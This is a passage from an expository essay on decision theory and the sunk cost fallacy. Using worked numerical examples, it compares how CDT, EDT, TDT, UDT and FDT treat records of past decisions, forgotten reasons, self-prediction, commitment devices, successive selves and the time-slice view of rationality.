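The sponsor calculation assumed that the forecast would have been different if the firm's policy had been different. A sponsor could forecast just as accurately without that dependence. MacAskill imagines a predictor that relies on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. The predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so he expects an agent following FDT to treat the link between prediction and choice as mere correlation and take both boxes. If the sponsor had based its forecast on how often firms from the same town finish their projects, adopting a policy of finishing would not have brought in the 50.

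He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the calculators compute different functions. If its meaning is reversed abroad, they compute the same function and differ only in notation. He concludes that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

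A recent proposal, pragmatic FDT, tries to avoid the question of when two algorithms are the same. The agent begins with the act that CDT recommends and that act's expected value. It then looks for correspondences between its own decision process and other processes, allowing any relabelling of inputs and outputs, so the two calculators correspond however one reads the sign. For each correspondence, it works out the best policy, weighting the benefits by the probability that the correspondence is real. It adopts the best of these policies if that policy beats the CDT act, and otherwise follows CDT.

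Suppose the firm assigns probability p to the sponsor's forecast corresponding to its policy in this way, and expects no payment otherwise. Always finishing is worth 20 + 50p and quitting in a bad market is worth 22, so finishing is better if p is more than 0.04. The firm can investigate p, for example by finding out how the sponsor makes its forecasts or testing whether they change when a firm changes its policy. With the sponsor who consults local averages, the firm would find no usable correspondence and would quit.

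This makes the theory easier to apply, but the right choice then depends partly on how good the agent is at finding correspondences. Two firms with the same project and sponsor can choose differently because only one has worked out how the sponsor makes its forecasts.

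## When a record of one's own decisions is evidence

An agent that still has everything it considered when it made an earlier decision learns nothing from a note of the decision itself. Suppose its decision procedure is a function D, which turned the input x into the output D(x) on Monday. On Friday the agent remembers x and can run D again. It could work out D(x) without the note, so for any hypothesis k about the world

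P(k | x, D(x)) = P(k | x).

For example, suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad. A surveyor gives a favourable report with probability 0.8 if the project is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the firm starts the project whenever the report is favourable. A favourable report raises the probability that the project is good from 0.5 to 0.8. If the firm still has the report on Friday, remembering that it started the project leaves the probability at 0.8. A manager who treated the decision as a second favourable report would get 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, because she would count the same survey twice.

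This argument assumes that the agent has kept x and has the resources to run D again. An accountant who spent three weeks valuing a company and kept only her conclusion may do better to trust it than to redo the work in an afternoon, even with all the documents in front of her. The argument also covers only the decision itself, and seeing how the decision turned out gives the agent new information.

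### Forgotten reasons

Suppose the firm has lost the surveyor's report and remembers only that it started. It would have started with probability 0.8 if the project was good and 0.2 if it was bad, so

P(good | started) = (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Finishing costs another 30 and brings in 50 if the project is good and nothing if it is bad. Without the record, the firm would value finishing at 0.5 × 50 − 30 = −5 and quit. The record raises the probability that the project is good to 0.8, so finishing is worth 0.8 × 50 − 30 = 10. The firm finishes because it started, but it isn't honouring a sunk cost, because a newcomer who knew that the firm had started under this rule would reach the same conclusion without having paid anything. If the firm started every project whatever the surveyor found, its record would not be evidence that the project is good.

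All four decision theories recommend finishing here. CDT and EDT agents update on the record as evidence. A TDT agent does too, because the project's quality doesn't depend on the computation the agent is now running. A UDT agent treats the record as an input and chooses in advance what to do for each record it might find. Finishing after a record of having started gains 20 with probability 0.4 and loses 30 with probability 0.1. This adds 8 − 3 = 5 to the policy's value, which equals the updating agent's expected gain of 10 multiplied by the 0.5 probability of finding such a record.

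The amount an agent paid can be evidence too. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) models the sunk cost fallacy as a response to limited memory. An investor estimates that a project is worth X, learns the cost c₁ of starting it, and decides whether to start. She then learns the cost c₂ of completing it. If she remembers X, she completes the project whenever c₂ is no more than X, and c₁ makes no difference. But people often remember what they spent and forget why. A doctoral student may know that she has been in her program for five years but have no record of why she enrolled.

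An investor who has forgotten X should complete the project if c₂ is no more than the average value of the projects she would have started at cost c₁. When starting is expensive, she starts only projects that look very promising, so a higher c₁ is a sign of a higher X.

Suppose X and c₂ are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. If starting costs 16, the best plan is to start projects worth at least 60 and complete them if that costs at most 80, the average value of projects worth between 60 and 100. A project worth exactly 60 then breaks even, because she completes it with probability 0.8 at an average cost of 40, and 0.8 × (60 − 40) = 16. If starting costs 31.50, the best plan is to start only projects worth at least 80 and complete them if that costs at most 90. Suppose a project is worth 85 and would cost 82 to complete. She has forgotten its value, so she abandons it if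 she paid 16 to start and completes it if she paid 31.50. Her choice changes on the amount test but not on the cut-off test, which keeps her beliefs the same.

A high c₁ is instead a reason to stop if projects that are expensive to start tend to be less profitable in the long run. Baliga and Ely mention a survey in which petroleum geologists were less willing to continue exploring when the company had drilled more dry wells.

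Baliga and Ely prove that the investor will want to carry out each stage of the plan that has the highest value in advance, so following the best policy doesn't conflict with updating. Several other pairs of rules for starting and completing may be stable in the same way but worth less. An investor following CDT could be using one of these worse pairs and have no reason to change either rule by itself. Under UDT, she chooses the two rules together and gets the best pair.

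Baliga and Ely also ran an experiment in which people learned a project's profit and starting cost, and later its completion cost. When participants could see all the figures at the second stage, they tended to add the starting cost to the completion cost, and so gave up too often. When they had to remember the profit, the effect reversed, and they were roughly 20–30 per cent more likely to complete a project with a large starting cost than one with a small starting cost. The reversal supports the memory theory, but the model predicts no bias when people have all the figures, so it doesn't explain the first result. Baliga and Ely suggest that people may be applying a habit learned from projects where high early costs led to overruns, but allow that there may be another explanation.

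An agent may also rely on its own investment because it never knew the total value. Gwern's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* discusses digger wasps, which fight harder the more food they have contributed, regardless of the total. One explanation is that a wasp can't assess the total and knows only what it collected, so its own contribution is a rough measure of what it stands to lose.

A related argument appeals to Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why someone put it there. A manager who can't see the point of a half-finished project should consider that her predecessors may have known something she doesn't. Gwern warns that an organisation may cancel worthwhile projects if it polices sunk costs aggressively after its managers have forgotten what the projects were for. Baliga and Ely interpret Lou Gerstner's first months at IBM in 1993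 similarly. He kept to his predecessor's restructuring plan, and they suggest that the plan preserved some information that IBM had otherwise lost.

One objection is that people usually know more later. In the standard examples of the fallacy, someone continues after learning that the project is bad, as Britain and France did with Concorde. Suppose the firm that lost its first report gets an unfavourable result from a second, independent survey that is right 95% of the time. The odds that the project is good fall from 4:1 to 4:19, a probability of 0.17, so the firm should quit. Without the record the probability would be only 0.05, so the record still counts, but the new survey outweighs it. Later knowledge therefore limits how often a record should change a decision. The objection is weakest when the earlier decision-maker had less information but much more time to think.

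### Runs of overruns

An agent that has kept its old estimates alongside the results can check how accurate its method is. It couldn't learn this by recalculating, because the same method gives the same number for the same input even if the method is bad.

In the LessWrong post *Visions and Mirages*, OrphanWilde imagines someone who keeps discovering new steps in a project. She has done everything she originally planned and still has as much work ahead as when she started. At each point, the remaining work seems worth doing. OrphanWilde asks when she should give up.

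One commenter replied with a rough calculation. A worker can see five days of work and allows one more for surprises, which assumes that each day's work will uncover 0.2 days of new work. She works for a day and finds another day's worth, so she still has five days in front of her. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The commenter assumes that the second day will uncover nothing, which makes one success in two trials and a rate of 0.5. The five known days should then uncover 2.5 more, those should uncover another 1.25, and so on, for a total of

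5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 days.

If the second day also uncovers a day's work, the same method gives a rate of 3/5 and a forecast of 12.5 days, whereas the commenter put it at 15. The forecast grows by another 2.5 days each time this happens. If finishing is worth 18 days of work to her, she should continue after the fourth such day, when the forecast is 17.5, and give up after the fifth, when it is 20. At that point she can still see only five days of work ahead, and the forecast doesn't include the five days she has already done. Those days matter because each gave her more evidence of how quickly new work turns up.

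Her expectations at the start also matter. The commenter compared her with someone who can see five days of work but knows from experience that such projects take about 15. That person has no reason to worry about the first couple of days of extra work.

OrphanWilde insisted that readers assume the worker is updating correctly throughout. Several commenters answered that she then couldn't keep raising her estimate of the total for long. If she expects to raise it tomorrow, she should raise it today, because a consistent estimate already equals the average of the estimates she thinks she might have tomorrow. She could still be unlucky many times in a row, though a longer run is less likely. Another commenter described a bridge that keeps falling behind schedule, and had to invent ever stronger reasons to continue, from a new stadium on the far side to a whole new town and finally a terrorist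 threat. OrphanWilde later explained that another party had been adding the work deliberately, so the case involves exploitation as well as forecasting.

Past failures can raise, lower or leave unchanged the chance that the next attempt succeeds. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Preston McAfee and colleagues argue that past investment is irrelevant to whether a firm should continue only if the hazard is exactly constant. The hazard is the chance that the next unit of effort completes the project, given that it isn't yet complete. Someone looking for a key that is in one of six drawers has a 1/6 chance with the first drawer and a 1/2 chance after finding four empty. Someone rolling a fair die until a six comes up has a 1/6 chance every time. Someone who thinks the die is as likely as not to lack a six starts with a 1/12 chance, which falls to about 1/18 after four failures.

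The four theories handle these forecasts alike, because how much work remains doesn't depend on what the agent now chooses.

### Predicting one's future conduct

The employer can use the record of Davis's job applicant to predict how she will behave, even though she wanted it ignored because it was in the past. She can also use it to predict her own behavior when the value of a choice depends on what she will do later.

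Suppose a woman has started six evening courses and finished one. By the rule of succession, the probability that she will finish the next one is (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 1/4. Enrolling costs 20, finishing would cost another 30, and the certificate is worth 100. She gains 50 if she enrols and finishes, and loses 20 if she drops out, so enrolling is worth 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 20 = −2.5. She therefore shouldn't enrol, and what she spent on the earlier courses doesn't affect this result.

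The reasons behind her record may change the forecast. If she dropped four of those courses because she was working night shifts, and she no longer does, the other two are a better guide. She finished one and dropped one, so the rule gives 1/2 and enrolling is worth 15. Her determination to finish this time wouldn't justify the change if she was just as determined before. She needs to identify something that was different then and would have affected what she did.

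Under CDT and EDT, whether to finish is a separate, later choice, which she can only predict when she enrols. Under UDT, she evaluates enrolling and finishing as a single policy, which is worth 50 if she can rely on herself to carry it out. Her record is evidence about whether she can. If she dropped the earlier courses because they turned out to be useless, dropping out may have been part of a good policy. If she dropped them through tiredness or temptation, her policy didn't fully control what she did. Her prior must then allow for such lapses, and the best policy may be to enrol only if her record is good enough.

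### Evidence about the present choice

A record can also suggest what an agent is about to do now. Take the woman whose memory an experimenter erases between two identical questions. She loses 10 for each yes and gets 30 if she says yes both times. Suppose that each time he asks, he also tells her how often she said yes in ten earlier sessions. If she said yes in eight, then under CDT she might put the probability that she says yes on the other occasion at 0.8. Saying yes is then worth 24 − 10 − 8 = 6 and saying no is worth −8, so she says yes. If she said yes in only two, saying yes is worth 6 − 10 − 2 = −6 and saying no is worth −2, so she says no. Under TDT, and under EDT if she is certain that the two answers match, she says yes whatever the record.

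Under CDT, a record has the opposite effect in the case where Death waits in Damascus or Aleppo. A traveller who has usually chosen Damascus in this case might think there is a 0.7 probability that Death has gone there. Aleppo is then worth $700 and Damascus $300. But once she leans towards Aleppo, she has reason to think that Death predicted this, and Damascus starts to look better.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can assign a probability to an act while deliberating about it. Isaac Levi argued that it can't, because a deliberating agent must regard each option as open, and an act it is already certain it won't do is no longer an option for it. A related argument is about measurement. People often measure an agent's probabilities by the bets it would accept, but a bet on its own choice can change the choice. For example, in a bad market the firm loses 5 if it finishes the project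 and nothing if it quits. If a bookmaker offers the firm a bet that pays 10 if it finishes, the firm should buy it at any price below 5 and then finish. That price would usually be taken to mean that the firm gave finishing a probability of 0.5, even though it was sure to quit without the bet.

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, rejected Levi's conclusion. The betting example shows that bets are a poor measure of some beliefs, but a person can still have those beliefs. A man who has ordered the same lunch for 200 days can reasonably expect, as he reads the menu, to order it again, but he can't sensibly treat this expectation as a reason to order it.

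The dispute affects CDT more than EDT. An agent following EDT needs the probability of each outcome given each act, but it doesn't need a probability for the act itself, as long as that probability isn't zero. Under CDT, the woman in the experiment needs a probability that her other answer is yes. If she isn't allowed to predict her own answers, it is hard to see where she would get that probability.

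### Known and impossible outputs

A deterministic procedure has a more serious problem if it knows its own output. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act the agent won't take. EDT then has no way to evaluate those acts, because

P(k | a, e) = P(k and a | e)/P(a | e)

involves dividing by zero. One remedy is to leave the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, but this can give the wrong answer. In their example, an agent will take the best act only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Suppose that act is worth 20 more than the alternative, and that a damaged agent would need to pay 50 to be reset. Under EDT, the agent values the best act at 20 − 50 = −30, since taking it would be a sign of damage. It chooses the worse act, even though choosing the better one wouldn't cause any damage.

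CDT and TDT avoid dividing by zero because CDT's formula sets the act from outside and TDT's sets the computation, though TDT still has to work out what a different output would imply. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that searches for proofs of the form "if the procedure returns this policy, the result is that outcome", starting with the best outcome. Suppose someone uses it to evaluate a procedure that always returns Low, when High, Med and Low would have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the procedure never returns Med. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if it returns Med, the result is 3" is also provable, and the search may recommend Med.

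The problem doesn't arise when this version of UDT evaluates its own choice. If it could prove that it never returns a certain policy, it could also prove that this policy brings the best outcome. It would then return the policy, and the first proof's conclusion would be false. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent can't rule out any of its own options in this way. This is close to Levi's requirement that a deliberating agent regard its options as open, although here it follows from how the procedure works.

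A related problem arises when an agent reads a forecast of its choice before choosing. Suppose an honest predictor will give the firm a note saying whether it will finish or quit. If the firm quits whatever it reads, only a note predicting that it will quit can be true. If it always does the opposite of what it reads, neither note can be true, so the predictor cannot give it one. If it always does what it reads, either note would be true, but neither would help it decide which choice is better. Someone who thinks "I have always carried on, so I will carry on now" is in a similar position. She may appear to be honouring sunk costs, but she gives no weight to what she has spent. Instead, each decision adds to the record on which she bases the next.

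An agent could also find a record of something it believed it would never do. Suppose a firm believes that its rule is never to start an uninsured project, then finds a record of having started one. If it was certain of both the rule and its records, it gave this discovery a probability of zero and cannot update on it. A more cautious firm might think that such a record would appear with probability 0.001 through a clerical error, 0.0001 through a slip in applying the rule, and 0.01 through a misunderstanding of its own rule. If these are the only explanations and they don't overlap, the probability that it has misunderstood its rule is now 0.01/0.0111, or about 0.9. It should therefore also be less confident in its predictions of its future choices. A firm following UDT needs a similar prior, as it did in the case where it had started a project by mistake.

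### Inferring sunk costs from behaviour

Researchers also use records of past choices to find out whether people and animals honour sunk costs. In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues reported that humans, mice and rats do. Their subjects had limited time to collect rewards, and could accept a reward with a known waiting time but leave before the wait was over. Among subjects with the same time left to wait, those who had already waited longer were more likely to stay.

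*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2022) argues that an agent that ignores sunk costs would show the same pattern. The paper attributes this to attrition bias, which arises when the cases that drop out differ from those that remain. Its example is an economist queuing for coffee, who wants it more on some mornings than on others.

Suppose she is keen on half of all mornings and never leaves the queue on those days. On the other mornings, she has a 1/2 chance of leaving in each five-minute period. With five minutes left to wait, her chance of staying is 0.75 if she has just joined, 0.83 if she has already waited five minutes and 0.9 if she has waited ten. The chance rises because she has left by then on many of the mornings when she was less keen, not because the time she has waited affects her choice.

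Ott and colleagues simulated a million trials of an agent whose willingness to wait varied around 18 seconds. The agent accepted an offer if it was willing to wait the full delay. Its willingness then changed randomly each second, and the agent left if its willingness fell below the time remaining. The simulation reproduced the pattern that Sweis and colleagues had found.

Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), a group that included Sweis, replied in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. They reran the simulation with an agent that accepted every offer. This reduced the attrition bias, but the apparent sunk cost effect was at least as strong. They attribute the effect to two other features of the model, a threshold for leaving that falls as the agent waits and a willingness that can drift upwards without limit. They conclude that the model itself is sensitive to sunk costs.

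This conclusion uses the term too broadly. The threshold falls because less time remains, and an agent that ignores sunk costs should still consider the time remaining. The simulated agent chooses based on its present willingness and the time remaining, regardless of how long it has waited. Accepting every offer also removes only the initial selection. Agents whose willingness drifts downwards still leave during the wait, and Ott and colleagues count these departures as part of the bias.

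Redish and colleagues have a stronger case when they compare the model with their data. The model failed to match at least one of their two main measures in every group of mice and rats they tested. They also found that time already spent waiting mattered mainly when the remaining wait was longer than the subject would usually accept. The simulation therefore shows that the original pattern isn't enough to establish that animals honour sunk costs, but the animals may still have done so.

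Ott and colleagues propose a test that would separate the two explanations. At a random moment during the wait, the experimenter would replace the remaining time with a new, randomly chosen one. The time a subject had already waited would then no longer be linked to the offer it had accepted. In their simulations, the apparent effect disappeared under this design and returned when they made the agent more willing to wait with each passing second.

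## Keeping to one's own earlier decisions

On Monday a woman decides to go for a run on Friday. On Friday it is raining and she would rather stay in. She has spent nothing, and she remembers everything she considered on Monday, so she learns nothing new from the decision. She may still feel that having decided gives her a reason to go.

That reason is hard to identify. As Andreou explains in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, a commitment looks redundant if the agent would prefer the option anyway, and irrational if she wouldn't. *Rational Self-Commitment* illustrates the problem with Ulysses, a man who decides to go straight home past a bar where his friends will invite him in. If he can easily decline, he didn't need to decide beforehand, but if he would otherwise give in, the decision alone is unlikely to get him home.

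### Paying to bind a later self

Robert Nozick suggested that a tendency to honour sunk costs could help people keep to an earlier decision when the decision alone wouldn't be enough. In the Prindle Institute's version of his argument, someone buys a concert ticket on Friday to make herself more likely to go on Saturday, because she knows she hates wasting money.

Suppose that on Friday she values going at 70, ignoring the ticket price. On Saturday she will be tired and staying in will seem better by 15, but wasting the ticket will feel as bad as losing half its price. If she pays 40, wasting the ticket would feel like losing 20, which outweighs the 15, so she goes. By her Friday valuation, she gains 70 − 40 = 30. If the ticket were free, wasting it wouldn't bother her, so she would stay in and gain nothing.

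Steele, who defends the economists' doctrine against Nozick, points out that someone who reasoned in this way might refuse a free ticket and insist on paying $40. This is odd but not absurd, since in the example she would be right to pay, by 30 to 0. The doctrine survives instead because the $40 isn't sunk on Friday. She can still keep it then, so she may count everything that paying it would bring about, including how she will feel on Saturday. By Saturday it is sunk. Nozick's argument shows that on Friday she benefits from being someone who will count it on Saturday, which is a reason to have the tendency. A causal theorist can say the same about a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

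Relying on this tendency to get herself to the concert is also needlessly expensive. She could instead accept the free ticket and give a friend 20 to return only if she goes. She would then go and end up with 70 instead of 30. This would work even if she ignored sunk costs, because on Saturday she could still recover the 20 by going. But Andreou notes that suitable commitment devices can be hard to find, and that a procrastinator may put off looking for one.

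*Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (Hong, Huang and Zhao, 2018) describes another way a past payment can influence a later self. It models a person's present and future selves as players in a game. The person has a limited memory and present bias, a tendency to pursue immediate gratification. A self that thinks the person is likely to succeed may therefore do something costly now to signal this to a later self that would otherwise not make the effort.

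For example, a student may know today whether her chance of passing a course is 0.8 or 0.4, but later remember only what she spent on books and that the higher chance had a prior probability of 0.4. Passing is worth 100 and the work costs 30. When the time comes to work, she will give passing half weight because it is still in the future. If she believes her chance is 0.8, she will work, since 0.5 × 80 = 40 is more than 30. If she can't infer her chance from what she spent on books, she will estimate it at 0.56, value passing at 0.5 × 56 = 28, and give up.

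Today the work and the result are both in the future, so she gives half weight to each. Getting her later self to work is worth 0.5 × (80 − 30) = 25 to her if her chance is 0.8, and 0.5 × (40 − 30) = 5 if it is 0.4. Only a student with the better chance would spend 10 on books for this purpose. Her later self can infer from the books that her chance is good, so she does the work. If she had spent only 3, her later self could infer nothing, because 3 would have been worth spending with either chance.

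As in Baliga and Ely's model, the past cost matters as evidence, and it would make no difference to someone who remembered her chance of passing. Unlike their investor, the student spends the money in order to create the evidence. Hong and colleagues find that sunk costs play this signalling role especially when present bias is severe. When it is milder, sunk costs can instead help the selves to coordinate. The results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory experiment were consistent with the model. *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency* reports another experiment, which showed that sunk costs can make subjects better off by getting them to put in more effort. So Nozick was probably right that the tendency to honour sunk costs can be useful, though someone who could keep to her plans without it would save the money.

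### Successive selves as players

Schelling (1980) describes a boy who decides, while warm, to go to bed with one blanket too few. He wakes up cold in the night, curses his earlier self for removing the blanket and resolves to put it back the next day. But at bedtime he is warm again and makes the same decision.

Decision theorists often model a person who makes decisions over time as a series of agents, each of which chooses at one time. As Natalie Gold explains in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, an earlier agent can change a later one's incentives or remove some of its options, but it can't use willpower. A plan in this model is only a prediction of what the later agents will want to do.

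Gold takes an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. A woman must give up one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order, and each week she gives that evening's film double weight. On the first Saturday she compares 6 for tonight's film with 5 for next week's, and puts off the report. She puts it off again on the next two Saturdays, when she compares 10 with 8 and then 16 with 13, so she misses the best film. If she foresees this, she still puts off the report for a week, but writes it on the second Saturday because she knows she would otherwise miss the film worth 13.

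Gold and Robert Sugden devised another example, a prisoner's dilemma between one person's selves. Jo can study or rest on each of two days before an exam. Studying costs her 3 on the day and adds 5 to her payoff on exam day. Each day's Jo cares about all three days but counts her own day double. Studying is therefore worth 5 − 6 = −1 to her whatever the other Jo does, so both rest and get 0. If both had studied, each would have valued the outcome at 10 − 6 − 3 = 1. Even if the first Jo has studied, the second can't recover that effort and would still lose 1 by studying.

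Gold's solution is team reasoning, which Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed separately to explain cooperation in groups. A member of a team asks what the team should do, rather than what she should do as an individual, and then does her part. Here the team is the person over time. Each day of study brings that person 5 − 3 = 2, so Jo studies if she identifies with the person over time.

In this example she would study even if she expected her later self to rest. Gold finds that implausible, since people don't usually start a demanding plan unless they expect to follow through. She therefore changes the exam so that Jo gets 10 if she has studied on both days and nothing otherwise. The person over time now gets 10 − 6 = 4 from two days of study, −3 from one and 0 from none. If p is the probability that the second Jo will also reason as part of the team, and she will rest if she doesn't,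 the first Jo should study if

4p − 3(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be more than 3/7.

The second Jo would rest here only if she cared about nothing but her own day. With the double weighting from before, once the first day's study was done, she would compare 10 − 6 = 4 for studying with 0 for resting, and would study without any team reasoning. She would have an ordinary reason to continue, because the first day's work has made the second day's more productive, and the effort already spent would be irrelevant.

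Gold also explains why a resolution by itself should fail in the standard model. People make resolutions to resist inclinations they expect to have. When a later self remembers a resolution, she has reason to think it conflicts with what she wants now, so she should abandon it if she considers only her present interests. A self that identifies with the person over time shares the planner's aims and can follow the plan unless she suspects it was a bad one. But on Bacharach's account, which Gold uses, this identification is a psychological process and doesn't result from reasoning. Team reasoning can therefore explain how people keep resolutions, but it doesn't show that someone who breaks one has reasoned badly.

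### What one lapse costs

The psychologist George Ainslie offers a different reason to keep a resolution. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes his example of a sober alcoholic who wants one last binge today and sobriety from tomorrow. If he drinks today, he has less reason to believe he will stop tomorrow, because tomorrow's self will behave much as today's did. On this view, he can stay sober for good or keep drinking, but he can't have only the last binge. The post applies the same idea to plans in general. Someone who breaks a plan loses credibility with her later selves, who may then stop making sacrifices for goals they all share.

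Suppose an evening's drinking gives the man 10 units of pleasure and does 15 units of harm to his health later, and that he gives half weight to everything except the present evening. Drinking tonight is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 to him, while drinking on a later evening is worth 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5. He should therefore abstain if a drink tonight would lead to more than one extra evening of drinking.

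One lapse may do less damage than Ainslie's example suggests. If the man has been sober for two evenings, the rule of succession gives him a 4/5 chance of being sober on a later evening if he abstains tonight and 3/5 if he drinks. If these predictions are accurate, a drink tonight adds 30 × 0.2 = 6 evenings of drinking over the next 30, so he should abstain. After 30 sober evenings, the chances are 32/33 if he abstains and 31/33 if he drinks. A drink then adds only about 0.9 of an evening of drinking, so he should have it. A lapse matters more when it takes someone below a threshold. In the pass-or-fail exam, Jo would still study if her confidence in her later self fell from 0.9 to 0.8, but she would rest if it fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

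An agent following CDT can accept this argument for abstaining, because each step is causal. Tonight's drink leaves a memory, which changes what the man's later selves expect and therefore what they do. If he won't remember tonight, he has no such reason to abstain. The argument can also fail if he knows when the series of choices will end. On the last of 30 evenings he has no later choices to influence, so he drinks. On the 29th he knows he will drink the next evening whatever he does, so he drinks then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier evening, back to the first.

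The timeless version doesn't depend on memory. If the same procedure is certain to return the same output on all 30 evenings, the man can reason on the first evening that abstaining loses him 2.5 tonight and gains him 29 × 2.5 = 72.5 on the others. Drinking tonight wouldn't cause him to drink later, but the procedure that returned "drink" tonight would return it again. He would reach the same conclusion under EDT if he were certain that his choices matched.

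This certainty was reasonable for the woman whose memory the experimenter erased, but the man usually has different memories each evening, and often a new excuse, so his inputs differ. TDT doesn't specify how closely the outputs should then match. Choosing a policy for all 30 evenings doesn't solve the problem either. If he can tell the evenings apart and judges policies by tonight's preferences, the best policy is to drink tonight and abstain on the other 29. He would choose to abstain on all 30 if he used the preferences he had before the first evening, when all the drinking was still in the future.

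UDT lets an agent judge a policy by its earlier beliefs, but someone facing temptation must also decide whether to use her earlier preferences. Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, calls it normatively ambiguous whether a person's committed choices are better than those made in the moment. Schelling's boy seems to make the wrong choice at bedtime, but choices made in advance aren't always wiser. Someone may resolve to work through every weekend and later be right to want a rest.

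### Plans made and plans never made

In the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, a resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even at points where she would do something else if she were choosing afresh. The "sophisticated" agent from the discussion of counterfactual mugging, by contrast, adopts only plans she expects to want to carry out. According to Andreou, if rational agents can be resolute, spending resources to remove or penalise the alternatives may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the same benefits.

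In Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent acts as she would have bound herself to act if she had been able to, judged by her initial beliefs. She doesn't need to have made a plan. The theory is close to UDT, and the two seem to recommend the same actions as long as they use the same account of what would follow from each choice. A CDT agent that rewrites itself is committed only from the time of the rewrite, but a cohesive agent doesn't need to have bound herself at any particular time.

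The difference between making a plan and having had reason to make one matters for the firm whose sponsor pays 50 if he predicts that it will finish even in a bad market. If the prediction is perfect and the firm knows about it from the start, the best plan is to finish whether the market is good or bad, and a firm following any of these three theories carries out that plan.

Suppose the firm hears about the sponsor only after the market has turned bad. Its only plan for a bad market was to quit, so a resolute firm quits, and the sponsor will have foreseen this and paid nothing. A firm following UDT finishes if its prior allowed for such sponsors, because the best policy included finishing after this news, even though the firm had never thought of doing so. A cohesive firm finishes for the same reason.

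An arithmetic error might also lead a firm without a sponsor to resolve to finish whether the market is good or bad. If a firm that follows UDT notices the error once the market is bad, it quits, because finishing only in a good market was the better policy in advance. A resolute firm would have to decide whether discovering the mistake releases it from its plan. If it considered itself bound just because it had resolved to finish, it would finish and lose another 5.

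Under UDT, then, having made a decision isn't itself a reason to carry it out. An agent follows the plan that was best in advance, whether or not it ever adopted that plan. Adopting a plan can still matter indirectly, for example if other people have relied on it. The woman who planned to run on Friday should go out in the rain if running whatever the weather was the best policy on Monday. If she had simply failed to consider rain, her decision wouldn't bind her.

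### A standing commitment

A recent proposal treats FDT as a theory of commitment, separate from the theory of rational choice. It starts from the premise, accepted by FDT's supporters and critics, that someone who may face a blackmailer able to predict her should bind herself in advance to refuse, if she can. Instead of binding herself case by case, she could commit now to do, in every situation, whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do beforehand. She would then do what FDT recommends, even in the Bomb case, but she could agree with FDT's critics that the act is irrational considered by itself. The author describes her attitude as something like cooperating with her past self.

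One can cooperate with a past self in this sense without honouring the costs that self has paid. When the two-stage project has no sponsor and the market turns bad, the firm's past self would have wanted it to quit, so a committed firm quits.

The commitment can't affect forecasts made before it, so the proposal's author goes too far in calling it tautologically good. A firm following CDT would exclude those forecasts, as it did when it rewrote itself at noon on Wednesday. The author replies that humans almost never face this problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. If that is true, the exception makes little practical difference to people, but it still means that not every agent has reason to make the commitment.

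The author has some reservations too. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment when her life was at stake is an empirical question. Someone who makes the commitment still needs a way to work out what would follow from her choice when the other party is similar but not identical to her. The author thinks this framing of FDT ultimately fails because anyone who tries to justify these choices as correct must face metaphysical questions, such as whether a choice can change the past.

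### The time-slice view

Brian Hedden holds that a rational agent owes nothing to her past self as such. Doody's *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (2019) explains this view, which Hedden calls time-slice rationality and on which all the fundamental requirements of rationality concern an agent's state at one time. One argument for it is that rationality should guide an agent from her present perspective, which may not include what she did last week. She can't follow the rule "carry out the plans you made yesterday" if she has forgotten them, and although she can follow the rule "carry out the plans you now believe you made yesterday", that rule is about her present beliefs.

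On Hedden's version, an agent's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. The woman can therefore treat Monday's decision to run like advice from a friend who knows her well. She may have good reason to follow it, particularly if she had more time to think on Monday, but she doesn't break a promise to anyone if she stays at home.

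Under UDT, as under the time-slice view, an earlier decision isn't binding simply because the agent made it. An agent that still has its prior can work out the best policy without knowing whether it ever made a plan. But that prior may include probabilities the agent no longer believes. After Omega's coin has landed tails, a UDT agent still gives heads a weight of one half when it decides whether to pay, whereas an agent following the time-slice view would rely on its present belief that the coin landed tails.

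If earlier choices have no authority, it is puzzling that departing from them can seem irrational. Doody compares two game shows. In the first, a contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then chooses which box to take home. She knows which box contains a beach holiday and which contains a skiing holiday. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in that box. This is sensible if the probability p that she will change her mind is at most 1/2, because she will get the voucher with probability 1 − p, compared with p if she puts it in the other box. But she does change her mind, and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher.

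In the second show, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise. The host has rolled a die to decide which holiday goes in which box, and everyone knows there is a 5/6 chance that the ranch holiday is in box B. She puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch holiday is in box A, and takes box A. Both contestants made a reasonable bet and lost the voucher, but Doody thinks only the first seems irrational. Abandoning an intention isn't what makes the first contestant seem irrational, since she may only have predicted what she would want.

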